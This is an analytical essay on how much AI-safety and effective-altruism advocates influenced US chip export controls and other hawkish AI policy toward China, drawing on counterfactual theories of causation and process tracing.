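# How Much Did AI Safety Advocates Shape US National-Security AI Policy?

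## The policies, the advocates and the dispute

Since 2018 the United States has increasingly restricted which advanced computer chips and chipmaking machines China may buy. Over roughly the same years, funders, researchers and officials who worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe established themselves in Washington. They paid for think tanks and wrote proposals, and some took government jobs. Some wanted the United States to slow China's progress in AI, or at least to stay ahead of China, and the government has since adopted several policies with that aim. How much of this policy would exist without their involvement?

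A safety-motivated advocate is a funder, think tank, official, company or writer whose main stated reason for working on AI policy is to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Hawkish AI policy is US policy that treats AI as a contest with China and aims to slow China down or speed the United States up.

### Chips and export controls

An export control forbids companies to sell certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules for goods that have both civilian and military uses. GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a 2024 review by the audit office of Congress, describes the licensing process. BIS publishes technical parameters, and an exporter whose product meets them applies for a licence. Officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State review the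 application, and BIS has 90 days to decide it or refer it to the President. For advanced chips bound for China, reviewers begin from a "presumption of denial", which means they refuse the licence unless the applicant produces evidence to overturn that presumption.

Two other instruments widen the system's reach. The Entity List names foreign companies and institutions that may not receive controlled US technology without a licence. The foreign direct product rule can apply US export law to goods that never pass through the United States, such as chips made abroad with certain American software or equipment. In 2020 BIS expanded this rule to cover any firm in the world that used US technology to make chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The October 2022 version was broader. *How the U.S.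 Stumbled Into Using Chips as a Weapon Against China* (Farrell and Newman, 2023) cites Kevin Wolf, who ran the American export-control system from 2010 to 2017. In Wolf's view, foreign factories depend so heavily on American equipment that the rule brings every such chip "on the planet" under US control.

Chips matter to AI policy because companies need so many of them to train the most capable models. Training a model means running an enormous number of arithmetic operations over a body of data. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that at the frontier this takes thousands of the most advanced processors and memory chips. People in the field call this resource compute. Few firms can supply it. Nvidia in the United States is a leading designer of AI chips, ASML in the Netherlands makes the leading machines for printing circuits onto silicon, and most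 of the other essential suppliers are also in the United States or allied countries. A government that wants to hold back a rival's AI can therefore restrict supply at several stages. It can refuse to sell the chips, the software and machinery for making them, and the components for building that machinery. The United States did all three in 2022.

### The measures in dispute

The argument is about a fairly short list of measures.

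- October 7, 2022: BIS restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. These are the October 2022 controls.
- October 17, 2023: BIS tightens them to catch chips that Nvidia had redesigned to slip under the limits.
- October 30, 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which makes companies report very large training runs to the government.
- November 19, 2024: the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, proposes a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence.
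- December 2, 2024: BIS extends the chip controls again, this time to a fast kind of memory.
- January 13, 2025: BIS announces the AI Diffusion rule, which would have limited AI chip exports to most of the world.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first of these in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), which lists nine changes. Exporters needed a licence for items bound for a Chinese supercomputer, and for equipment bound for Chinese factories that make logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories, even when no goods crossed a border. BIS justified the controls on military and human-rights grounds, citing weapons of mass destruction, faster battlefield decisions and the surveillance of Chinese citizens.

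The 2022 BIS rule set thresholds for both a chip's processing power and the speed at which it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia kept selling to China by making versions with that speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. So in 2023 BIS dropped the speed threshold and added one for processing power per unit of chip area, according to CSIS. The December 2024 rules added 140 companies to the Entity List, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025). The rules also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked close to the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle.

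The reporting thresholds are unusual among these policies because they fell mainly on American companies. The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and to any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of exactly that capacity, running at full speed, would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to reach the threshold for a model. The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreigners who rented their machines to train large models, which again raised the question of China. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

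By then the AI Diffusion rule had brought the same threshold, 10^26 operations, into export law. It controlled exports of the most advanced closed models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained system. For chips, it sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 partner countries were exempt from licensing. Most other countries could buy up to a fixed allocation, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) says that officials would refuse applications once a country had used up its allocation. China, Russia and other states under an arms embargo faced a presumption of denial. The Trump administration has since rescinded this rule too.

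The USCC's proposal was advisory, but MeriTalk reported that it was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations that year. It called for a programme devoted to "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commission defined as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. Commissioner Michael Kuiken said in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the work would have to be done through contracts with AI companies.

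Congress may add to the list. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a range of export-control bills, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

### Who counts as an advocate

Much of the argument is about effective altruism, a movement whose members use reasoning and evidence to work out how to do the most good for the most people. Nolan and Forlini (2026) explain in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that many of them have gone into AI safety because they believe advanced AI could well destroy humanity unless someone finds a way to keep it obedient to human instructions and values. Critics also speak of "longtermists", who believe that improving the far future is a key moral priority. These labels overlap, and none exactly matches the group whose influence is in dispute.

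The candidates can be sorted into three circles. The innermost contains people and funders who give catastrophic risk as their reason for acting, such as Jason Matheny. He researched threats to human survival at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, then worked at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up, and at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

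The middle circle holds the institutions that such funders pay for. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University opened in 2019 with money from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. A grant does not determine what an institution's staff believe. Kevin Wolf, for example, had made his career in export controls long before he became a senior fellow at CSET in February 2022. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* attacks the idea of a race with China and discloses that Coefficient Giving is the publication's main funder.

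The outer circle consists of people who share some of the advocates' ideas but act from other motives. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose 2021 report called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. He has also publicly warned that AI could threaten human existence, but it is unclear whether that makes him an AI safety advocate.

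In *Longtermists are pushing a new cold war with China*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, members of the movement disagreed over whether Schmidt counts as a longtermist. One participant said he does not, because he seems to regard AI much as an earlier generation regarded the nuclear bomb, as a dangerous technology that America should have before its competitors do. Another answered that this was too convenient, because if organisations with longtermist origins keep becoming competitors in an AI race, disowning each one when it does so protects the movement from blame by definition. The reply was that even if most longtermists worry about AI, not everyone who worries about AI is a longtermist. The objection about disowning is strong if the question is what effect the ideas had in Washington, but much weaker if the question is what a particular set of people and grants brought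 about. Several participants readily accepted the clearer cases, and one called the case for counting Matheny "substantially stronger" than the case for Schmidt.

Advocates' stated motives can also be mixed with business interests. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has warned of the dangers of powerful AI and called for tighter export controls, while his company competes with Chinese developers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a 2024 essay that the survival of the free world was at stake in the race to AGI. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund, which Transformer puts at more than $1.5 billion, to invest mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Outsiders cannot tell how much of either man's advocacy comes from fear and how much from business interests.

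Someone motivated by AI safety would not necessarily support the controls either. *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, posted on the same forum soon after the October 2022 announcement, treats the controls' effect on catastrophic risk as an open question.

The advocates' apparent influence on the same events depends on who counts as an advocate. For the October 2022 controls, counting only the innermost circle limits their share to a few officials like Matheny and whatever the grants behind them paid for. Counting the funded institutions adds CSET's papers on chip controls, along with Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who were at CSET before taking technology posts in the White House. Including Schmidt adds the 2021 commission report, and the advocates' influence starts to look very large. The middle circle is further complicated because CSET might have found another donor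 without Open Philanthropy, or might never have opened. Schmidt, by contrast, had his own fortune and reputation and did not need anyone's grant.

### Two opposed claims

The strongest charge against the advocates comes from the left. In February 2024, Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* said that the October 2022 controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET. It argued that senior White House figures who could dictate what the controls contained had been members of CSET, and had spoken and written at length while there about using export rules to hamper China's progress in AI. The magazine had made a similar case in May 2023, in an article that set off the forum quarrel over Schmidt. One participant in that quarrel disagreed with most of the article but accepted that CSET had been a major contributor to the controls.

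The opposing claim is that US-China rivalry would have produced the controls anyway. On this view, the advocates were at most early or well-placed members of a much larger movement. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) describes a debate over a wider ban on AI chips that arose among national-security and foreign-policy specialists as relations with China worsened. The case for a wider ban grew stronger after revelations that the Chinese military was evading existing bans through intermediaries and shell companies. The Congressional Research Service starts its history in 2018, the year before CSET was founded. The first Trump administration, then in office, put Huawei on the Entity List and later targeted the company's foreign suppliers.

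Officials of the second Trump administration now accuse effective altruists of nearly the opposite of what Jacobin alleges. In September 2026 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and its under secretary for research called the movement's ideology dangerous. Nolan and Forlini trace the hostility to the movement's reputation for AI "doom". The administration wants to avoid regulation, partly for fear of falling behind China, and it sees people who warn of extinction as an obstacle. The movement is thus accused of both stoking a race and obstructing one. Both charges could be true of the same person, who might want to keep advanced chips out of China and also want the government to oversee American laboratories. The Biden administration did both within thirteen months, with the chip controls of October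 2022 and the reporting order of October 2023.

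## What it means to say a policy would have happened anyway

The claim that rivalry with China would have produced the chip controls anyway is about a history that nobody observed. Lawyers handle such claims with the but-for test, under which one event caused another only if the second would not have occurred without the first. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on a similar idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* explains that, in his theory, when two events have both happened, the later one depends causally on the earlier if it would not have happened otherwise. The advocates' counterfactual influence on policy is likewise the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them.

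The test works well when a cause acts alone and nothing else would have produced the same result in its absence. An invented case shows where it fails. A minister is willing to ban exports of advanced chips, but nobody on her staff can write the ban. Two think tanks, Ash and Birch, can each write a workable draft. If she gets a draft, she will sign it. Otherwise she will do nothing.

Suppose both drafts reach the minister the same morning, and she reads both and signs. Without Ash's draft she would still have had Birch's, and vice versa. By the but-for test neither think tank caused the ban, although there would have been no ban if both had stayed silent. This is called symmetric overdetermination, because either draft, together with a willing minister, was enough. Sempere, in *Shapley values*, gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at roughly the same time. Each has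 a but-for impact of zero, so by this test neither gets credit for calculus.

Suppose Ash delivers on Monday and the minister signs on Tuesday. Birch would have delivered on Thursday, but it drops its half-written draft when it hears the news. This is pre-emption, in which one cause acts first and cuts off a backup that would have worked. The but-for test again gives zero for both, which is plainly wrong about Ash, whose draft became law. *Causation as Influence* (Lewis 2004) argues that pre-emption tests a theory of causation better than symmetric cases do, because people agree on the right answer. In symmetric cases, they are unsure whether each candidate is a cause or only the pair is.

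"It would have happened anyway" can describe two situations. The advocates and the China hawks may have persuaded the government together, or the advocates may have persuaded it first, so the hawks never had to finish making their case.

### Repairing the test

*Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) uses the example of a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not enough by itself, since the fire also needed something flammable nearby and no sprinkler overhead. It was not required either, because an overturned oil stove could also have burned the house. Mackie called such a cause an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. If A and B stand for the two delivered drafts and M for the willing minister, the ban happens exactly when (A and M) or (B and M) holds, so each draft is an INUS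 condition of the ban.

Before saying that A caused the ban on a particular occasion, Mackie usually also required that no rival sufficient condition was complete. When Ash delivers on Monday, Birch's draft never arrives, so Ash caused the ban. When both drafts arrive the same morning, both conditions are complete and neither draft qualifies as the cause. Mackie accepted this result. His example was a firing squad in which two bullets pierce a man's heart at the same instant. He thought the ordinary idea of a cause leaves such cases open, and that people are free to add a rule to settle them.

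Richard Wright, a legal scholar, supplied such a rule, the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (Wright 2001) says that a condition contributed to a result if some set of actual conditions was enough to produce the result and would not have been enough without that condition. A set that contains Ash's draft and the willing minister, but not Birch's draft, is enough for a ban, and it would not be enough without Ash's draft. The same reasoning applies to Birch when both drafts arrive together, so both think tanks contributed. It does not apply to Birch's unfinished draft, because a draft can become law only if it reaches the minister before she has signed something else. Wright's parallel is a fire that reaches a house after another fire has burned it down.

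Policy-making is often closer to another of Wright's examples than to the two fires. In a New York case from 1904, 26 mill owners discharged waste into one creek. No single discharge would have caused the harm, and removing any one of them would probably not have prevented it. If fifteen discharges were just enough to foul the creek, for example, each was a necessary member of a set made up of itself and fourteen others, so each owner contributed. Reports, briefings and hearings may combine in the same way when a minister acts after dozens of them. But Wright counts a contribution "no matter how minimal", so a junior researcher's memo and the military rivalry of two great powers can both count. The NESS test can therefore establish that advocates contributed to a policy, but it doesn't measure how much.

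Judges have used similar reasoning about the causes of a government policy. Many British firms had insurance against losses from disease within a set distance of their premises, typically 25 miles. When the government imposed national Covid restrictions in March 2020, insurers argued that the restrictions would have been imposed even without the few local cases. The UK Supreme Court rejected that argument in *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021). It held that every case that had occurred by then was an equally effective cause of the restrictions, although none was necessary or sufficient, because ministers had acted on information about all the cases in the country.

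Lord Hamblen and Lord Leggatt did not offer this as a general theory. In *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance UK Ltd* (2021), they disagreed with Wright so far as he treated causation as purely a matter of fact. They held that whether one of very many events counts as a cause depends on why someone is asking, and in this case the purpose was to decide what the insurers had agreed to cover. The right test for the advocates' influence also depends on the purpose of the question. A historian who wants to know whether the advocates contributed to a policy can use the NESS test, but a donor deciding whether the next grant will change anything needs the but-for test, however awkward it is.

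Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who work on formal models of causation, keep the but-for question but ask it with other facts held fixed. They describe a case using variables and equations that state how each variable depends on the others. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) proposes a version in which we may hold any of the other variables at their actual values, then change the suspected cause and see whether the result changes. When Ash delivers on Monday, Birch's draft does not reach the minister. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Ash's draft, the ban disappears, so Ash caused it. No choice of fixed facts makes the ban depend on Birch's draft in this way.

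When both drafts arrive together, only deleting both removes the ban, so under the 2015 definition the pair is the cause and each draft is "part of" a cause. The original 2001 definition let the analyst suppose Birch's draft was absent before testing Ash's, which made each draft a cause in its own right, as it is under the NESS test. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) gives conditions under which a NESS-style test and the earlier Halpern-Pearl approach always agree.

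All these repairs require knowing which draft the minister acted on, and that may not be clear from the documents. Lewis describes a sergeant and a major who shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers hear both orders but advance because of the major, since he outranks the sergeant. Suppose the minister received identical drafts from Ash and her defence chiefs, and she always does what the defence chiefs ask. Ash then had no effect, but its draft would still match the law word for word, and an archive holding both drafts would look the same as if both had persuaded her.

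### Four questions in place of one

Another difficulty with the definitions is that "the ban" covers many possible bans. Halpern considers a forest fire that lightning and an arsonist's match were each enough to start. If the model records only whether the forest burned, each is merely part of a cause. If it also records how the fire came about, or how fierce it was, each becomes a cause, because without the lightning, for example, there would have been a different fire. Lewis later came to a similar view. *Frankfurt-Style Counterexamples to Influence Theory of Causation* (Jovanovic, 2025) explains that he replaced simple dependence with "influence", a pattern in which different versions of one event would have gone with different versions of another. A version is the event specified down to its exact time and manner.

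For policy, the differences that matter most are in timing, scope, technical design and durability. Someone can have a large effect on one of these and little on another. If Birch's draft would have reached the minister on Thursday and become law on Friday, Ash brought the ban forward by three days, which hardly matters. But if Ash wrote a limit on processing power, while Birch would have listed forty Chinese companies by name, Ash determined the whole technical design of a ban that was coming anyway.

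The October 2022 controls raise the same questions about scope and design. Would a government without safety-motivated advocates have restricted chipmaking machines and the work of American engineers as well as the chips? Would it have set limits on both processing power and the speed of data exchange, a choice that left Nvidia room to redesign its chips for China? The advocates could also have had opposing effects, since a drafter worried about catastrophe might speed up a rule but make it narrower than a trade hawk would.

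How long a policy lasts limits its advocates' influence, even if they were wholly responsible for it. If advocates had caused every word of President Biden's reporting order, their direct effect on the law would still have ended within fifteen months. A version written by other people might have lasted longer, or it might have lasted less than a month.

Timing is the easiest of the four to put into numbers. Suppose advocates get a rule adopted today. Without them, suppose each coming year would have had a 50% chance of bringing the rule in at the year's end, if it had not arrived already. The average wait would have been

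1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/8 + … = 2 years.

The advocates' expected effect is therefore to bring the rule forward by two years. Yet there is a 75% chance (1/2 + 1/4) that the rule would have arrived within two years anyway. A sceptic who says it would probably have happened soon and an advocate who claims an average gain of two years are both right. Half of that average comes from the 25% of cases in which the rule would have taken longer than two years, which are easy to forget when picturing only the most likely outcome.

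A later repeal makes little difference to this calculation. If a new government were certain to scrap the rule after four years, whoever had introduced it, the advocates' work would add about 1.9 years of the rule in force. The possibility that the rule would never have come without them matters much more. Suppose the chance of that is one in five, and the odds are otherwise the same 50% a year. The rule would still have a 60% chance of arriving within two years without the advocates, but their work would add, on average, 3.6 years of the rule in force over the first ten years. Nobody has yearly odds like these for a real export control, and the odds would be unlikely to stay constant as relations with China worsened. But the calculation does show that advocates can have a substantial effect even when a rule would probably have come soon without them.

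### What to imagine away

Any such estimate depends on what we hold fixed when we imagine the advocates gone. Lewis points out that someone who imagines Julius Caesar commanding in the Korean War can hold fixed either Caesar's military knowledge or the weapons of that war. For causal questions, he recommended holding fixed the history before the imagined change, so the date of the change matters. If Open Philanthropy vanishes at the start of 2019, other donors have more than three years to take an interest in chips before October 2022, but hardly anyone has time to replace a single memo that vanishes in September 2022.

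The answer also depends on the background that the questioner takes for granted, which Mackie called the causal field. "What caused this man's skin cancer?" may mean why he developed it now and not earlier, and the answer may be exposure to radiation. It may instead mean why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not, and then radiation cannot be the answer. Similarly, worse relations with China are a natural answer to why Washington restricted AI chips in 2022 and not in 2012. But if the question is why a government already set on restraining China chose AI chips, the rivalry is part of the background, and the advocates' ideas are a much more promising answer. Some of the disagreement about the advocates' influence may come from people answering different questions.

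The result also depends on how much one imagines removing. Without one report, the people who wrote it still hold their opinions and know the minister's staff, so they can make the same case in person. Without one funder, the grants go but the people remain, and some of them find other employers. On Think Tanks, a website about policy research institutes, says that claims of influence rarely consider what would have happened without the study, and adds that anyone could have done the work "eventually". That may be true, but the funder may have paid mostly for the work to happen sooner. Removing the whole movement also removes its training programmes, its shared arguments and the people who would have replaced one another.

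Replacement matters most for jobs. Sempere imagines a post worth 100 units of good with seven qualified applicants. The organisation that offers the post has a but-for impact of 100, while whoever gets it has a but-for impact of zero, since six others could have done the work. Sempere uses this example to argue for Shapley values, a way of dividing credit for a joint result. But someone who is replaceable can still be a cause. In Mackie's example, Smith and Jones commit a crime that their boss would otherwise have given to other members of the gang, and Mackie still says that they caused it.

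Replacements are seldom identical, so the useful comparison is between the person who got the job and the next in line. In an invented example, a White House technology post has a shortlist of five, and the top three candidates all came through one funder's fellowship. Suppose a chip ban has a 60% chance of being adopted if a former fellow holds the post, and a 40% chance if an outsider does.

- Remove the person appointed, and another fellow takes the job. The chance stays at 60%, an effect of zero.
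- Remove the fellowship, and suppose that none of the three would then have applied. An outsider takes the job and the chance falls to 40%, an effect of 20 points.
- Remove the whole movement, and the outsider also has no published work on compute to draw on. If the chance then falls to 25%, the effect is 35 points.

All three answers are correct for the same history. The numbers could also move the other way if the fellows would have applied without the fellowship, or if defence analysts would have written about compute once nobody else was doing so. A claim about "the advocates' influence" therefore means little unless the writer specifies who is assumed to be absent and from what date.

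### Tracing the process

Nobody can rerun 2022 without the advocates, but researchers can look for traces that each rival explanation should have left, a method political scientists call process tracing. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) describes four tests for this evidence. The two that matter most here are the hoop test and the smoking-gun test. A hypothesis that fails a hoop test is ruled out, though passing does not prove it. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports a hypothesis, which may still be true if it fails. A straw-in-the-wind test only slightly changes how likely a hypothesis is. A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest, but single pieces of evidence that strong are rare in social science.

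Suppose the hypothesis is that Ash supplied the ban's technical limit. To pass one hoop test, Ash must have circulated the figure before the minister's officials settled on it. If an internal note with the same figure predates any contact with Ash, the hypothesis fails. An arithmetic error that appears in Ash's draft and in the law but nowhere else would be a smoking gun. The absence of such an error would be only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because a competent official would have corrected it.

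According to a 2014 article in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, these tests draw informally on Bayesian logic, in which evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses according to how much more likely it is under one than the other. To illustrate the difference between the tests with invented figures, suppose there is initially a 50% chance that Ash was the source. Suppose also that Ash's draft would predate the officials' note 95% of the time if Ash was the source and 50% of the time if not. Passing this hoop test raises the probability that Ash was the source to 66%, while failing it lowers the probability to 9%. Starting again from 50%, suppose the copied slip would turn up 20% of the time if Ash was the source and 1% of the time if not. Finding it raises the probability to 95%, while not finding it lowers the probability only to 45%.

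The method is only as reliable as the assumptions behind those figures. Collier takes an example from a Sherlock Holmes story in which a timid man is suspected of a savage killing. If timid men never kill savagely, he has failed a hoop test and is innocent, but if they sometimes do, his timidity is only a reason to doubt his guilt. Mahoney, another political scientist, notes more generally that hoop and smoking-gun tests weaken into straw-in-the-wind tests when there is considerable doubt about them. Such doubt is common in Washington. When a report and a rule share a phrase, officials may have copied the report, its writers may have heard what the officials were planning, or both may have taken the phrase from the same meeting.

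The influence of ideas is particularly hard to trace. Jacobs (2013) explains that ideas are difficult to measure, often occur alongside other plausible causes, and have much of their effect where historians cannot observe it. An official who fears an AI catastrophe may also fear the Chinese military, and may not know which fear determined their decision.

Even a perfect trace from Ash's draft to the law would show only that the minister used Ash's draft. Judging whether Birch would have delivered on Thursday requires separate evidence, such as an unfinished draft, a defence ministry options paper or a bill already before the legislature. If researchers find none, they should be less confident that the policy would have happened anyway, but they should not rule it out. People tend to stop work on a proposal once someone else has got it adopted, and an unused backup may leave very little on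 paper.

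## Other forces pushing the same way

When CSET opened in 2019, the US government had already blocked chip sales to Chinese supercomputers and was trying to keep the most advanced chipmaking machine out of China. Within two years it had also cut off Huawei and restricted sales to China's largest chipmaker. The officials who took these steps, the Republicans who wanted them to go further, and the companies that warned of a race with China all pushed for hawkish AI policy. If they would have produced the October 2022 controls without the AI safety advocates, the advocates made little difference to those controls.

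### Chip restrictions from 2015 to 2020

In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to ship its Xeon and Xeon Phi processors to Inspur, a Chinese company, for certain supercomputer projects. Intel applied and the department refused, as the company confirmed to The Register (2015). On February 18, 2015, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put four Chinese institutions on the Entity List: the National University of Defense Technology and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. According to BIS's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), the university had used American processors to build two supercomputers, which officials believed served "nuclear explosive activities".

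The End-User Review Committee made that decision. Its representatives from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury vote on the Entity List. A majority can add an organisation, but removing one takes a unanimous vote, so listings tend to accumulate under any president.

The US campaign over ASML began in 2018, after the Dutch government licensed the company to sell its most advanced machine, which cost $150 million and printed circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, to a Chinese customer. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* reports that the Commerce Department audited the machine and found too little American content to block the sale under US law, so the administration turned to persuasion. Pentagon officials met Dutch counterparts in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019. In June 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo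 urged the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to stop the sale, and spoke publicly of a "shared security interest". Rutte visited the White House on July 18. Charles Kupperman, the deputy national security adviser, raised the sale with him there, and Rutte received an intelligence report on what might follow if China got the machine. ASML's licence had expired on June 30, and the Dutch government did not renew it.

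CSET did not exist when this campaign began, so it could not have given Washington the idea of holding back Chinese chipmaking. The officials Reuters names were diplomats and security officials, and they argued on national security grounds.

The Huawei listing took effect on May 16, 2019. The same interagency committee made the decision, and Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced it "with the support of the President", Evertiq reported. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), prosecutors had charged Huawei with 13 crimes, including supplying financial services to Iran in breach of sanctions. This was the official ground for the listing, and it was unrelated to chips or AI.

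The official reason for a policy may differ from its actual aim. Two Republicans in Congress, Michael McCaul and Tom Cotton, later wrote that the ban on selling design software to Huawei's chip subsidiary was meant to impede the subsidiary's chip design and China's ambition to dominate 5G networks. The reasons BIS gave for the October 2022 controls may also be incomplete, since some of the people who drafted the controls may also have feared an AI catastrophe.

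Presidents could also relax these measures. Within days of listing Huawei, the U.S. Department of Commerce issued a 90-day licence for existing business, which its *Department of Commerce Issues Limited Exemptions on Huawei Products* (2019) describes as giving telecoms operators time to make other arrangements. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Chinese Telecom Companies Under Fire* (2019) pointed out that the government had already given ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company, an "exit ramp", and might do the same for Huawei if trade talks went well.

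Huawei got no such relief. It kept having its chips made abroad, and in May 2020 the Commerce Department extended the foreign direct product rule to stop this. In *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, Ross said that Huawei had "exploited" American rules, and the department described the change as narrow. The change applied only to products for Huawei and its listed affiliates.

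On December 18, 2020, a month before President Trump left office, BIS added SMIC, China's biggest chipmaker, to the Entity List. In the U.S. Department of Commerce announcement, Secretary Wilbur Ross gave the reason as "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology for military purposes. Officials would by default deny export licences for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below, and would judge most other items case by case. SMIC was mostly making older chips at the time. In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020), a Commerce official called the 10-nanometre limit a "forward-looking technology redline". Another said the department was not coordinating the measure with Joe Biden's transition team, which would have to decide for itself what to do next.

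Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden, said of the controls on China that "you can track it as a continuity of action between Trump One and Biden". In the same June 2026 interview with The Wire China, he credited Matt Pottinger, Trump's deputy national security adviser, and the people around him with stopping the ASML sale. Estevez's own reason for the 2022 controls was military, since he expected AI to drive future operations. As a Pentagon official, he had long argued that American forces should never have to enter a fair fight.

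Estevez ran the bureau that issued the rule, so his account of its purpose deserves considerable weight. But a former official also has an interest in presenting a contested rule as bipartisan. Two administrations can also share a purpose and choose very different means, and the interview did not cover what the rule would have looked like if other people had drafted it.

Some evidence suggests that AI was already on the agenda. Nazak Nikakhtar, who oversaw export controls for part of Trump's first term, told GZERO Media (2024) that AI came to the forefront after Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which required the government to control emerging technologies. But she was speaking six years later, when AI was a major topic in Washington, and may have remembered it as more prominent than it was.

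### Pressure from Congress

McCaul, then the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, thought the SMIC listing was much too weak. He and Senator Marco Rubio complained at once that it was "done for show and parochial commercial interests", according to the committee's *McCaul and Rubio Call for Strengthening of Entity List Rules for SMIC*. They objected that the presumption of denial covered only tools "uniquely required" to make advanced chips. Very few tools would qualify, because most of them also make older chips. The two men, citing the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, put the overlap at nearly 95%. In March 2021 they asked Biden's Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, to apply the foreign direct product rule to SMIC, according to the committee's *McCaul, Rubio Call for Strengthening of Entity List Rules for SMIC*.

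McCaul and Cotton went further in April 2021, after *The Washington Post* reported that Phytium, an apparently civilian Chinese company, was using American software to design chips for a military laboratory that tested hypersonic weapons. In their letter to Raimondo, included in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Cotton Ask Administration to Restrict Sale of Chip-Making Software to China*, they argued that an "end-user based approach", which restricts one buyer at a time, could not work against a government able to pass technology from any Chinese company to its army. They asked BIS to require a licence for every sale of chip-design software to China. They also wanted to apply the foreign direct product rule to any Chinese company designing chips at 14 nanometres or below.

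McCaul and Cotton's letter proposed a technical threshold for a whole country, and it reached Commerce eighteen months before the October 2022 controls. This would support the claim that such controls were coming anyway. Their argument rests on hypersonic weapons and the Huawei precedent, and the letter does not mention AI. Congressional staff may have read CSET's papers on chips, but McCaul and Cotton did not need them to make this case.

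However, their plan would have restricted different transactions. It would have made it hard for Chinese companies to have their own advanced chip designs manufactured, but Chinese AI companies could still have bought as many Nvidia chips as they could afford.

In March 2022 the same circle was still asking for a tougher listing of one company, SMIC. Rubio and McCaul (2022) wanted its threshold raised from 10 to 16 nanometres and "uniquely required" replaced by "capable of producing". They cited licensing data, which the House committee had released with bipartisan support, showing that BIS was denying less than 1% of applications to sell to SMIC. The company's sales grew 39% in 2021.

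The 2022 rule's thresholds of 16 and 14 nanometres had both appeared in Republican letters before BIS used them. Finding the same numbers in a think tank's paper would therefore be only weak evidence that BIS got them there.

McCaul and Rubio belonged to the minority party, so they could embarrass Commerce but not compel it to act. They and their colleagues have kept up the pressure. In April 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, was pressing Rubio, by then Secretary of State, over ASML's sales of older machines, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026).

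### Companies and the idea of a race

Defence contractors and technology companies also promoted a race with China, usually when they had something to sell or a regulation to avoid. The fullest account is a 2026 article in Transformer, which draws on a paper its writer co-wrote with Cambridge AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. According to the article, Americans began to fear losing the race in 2017, when China's State Council announced a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030.

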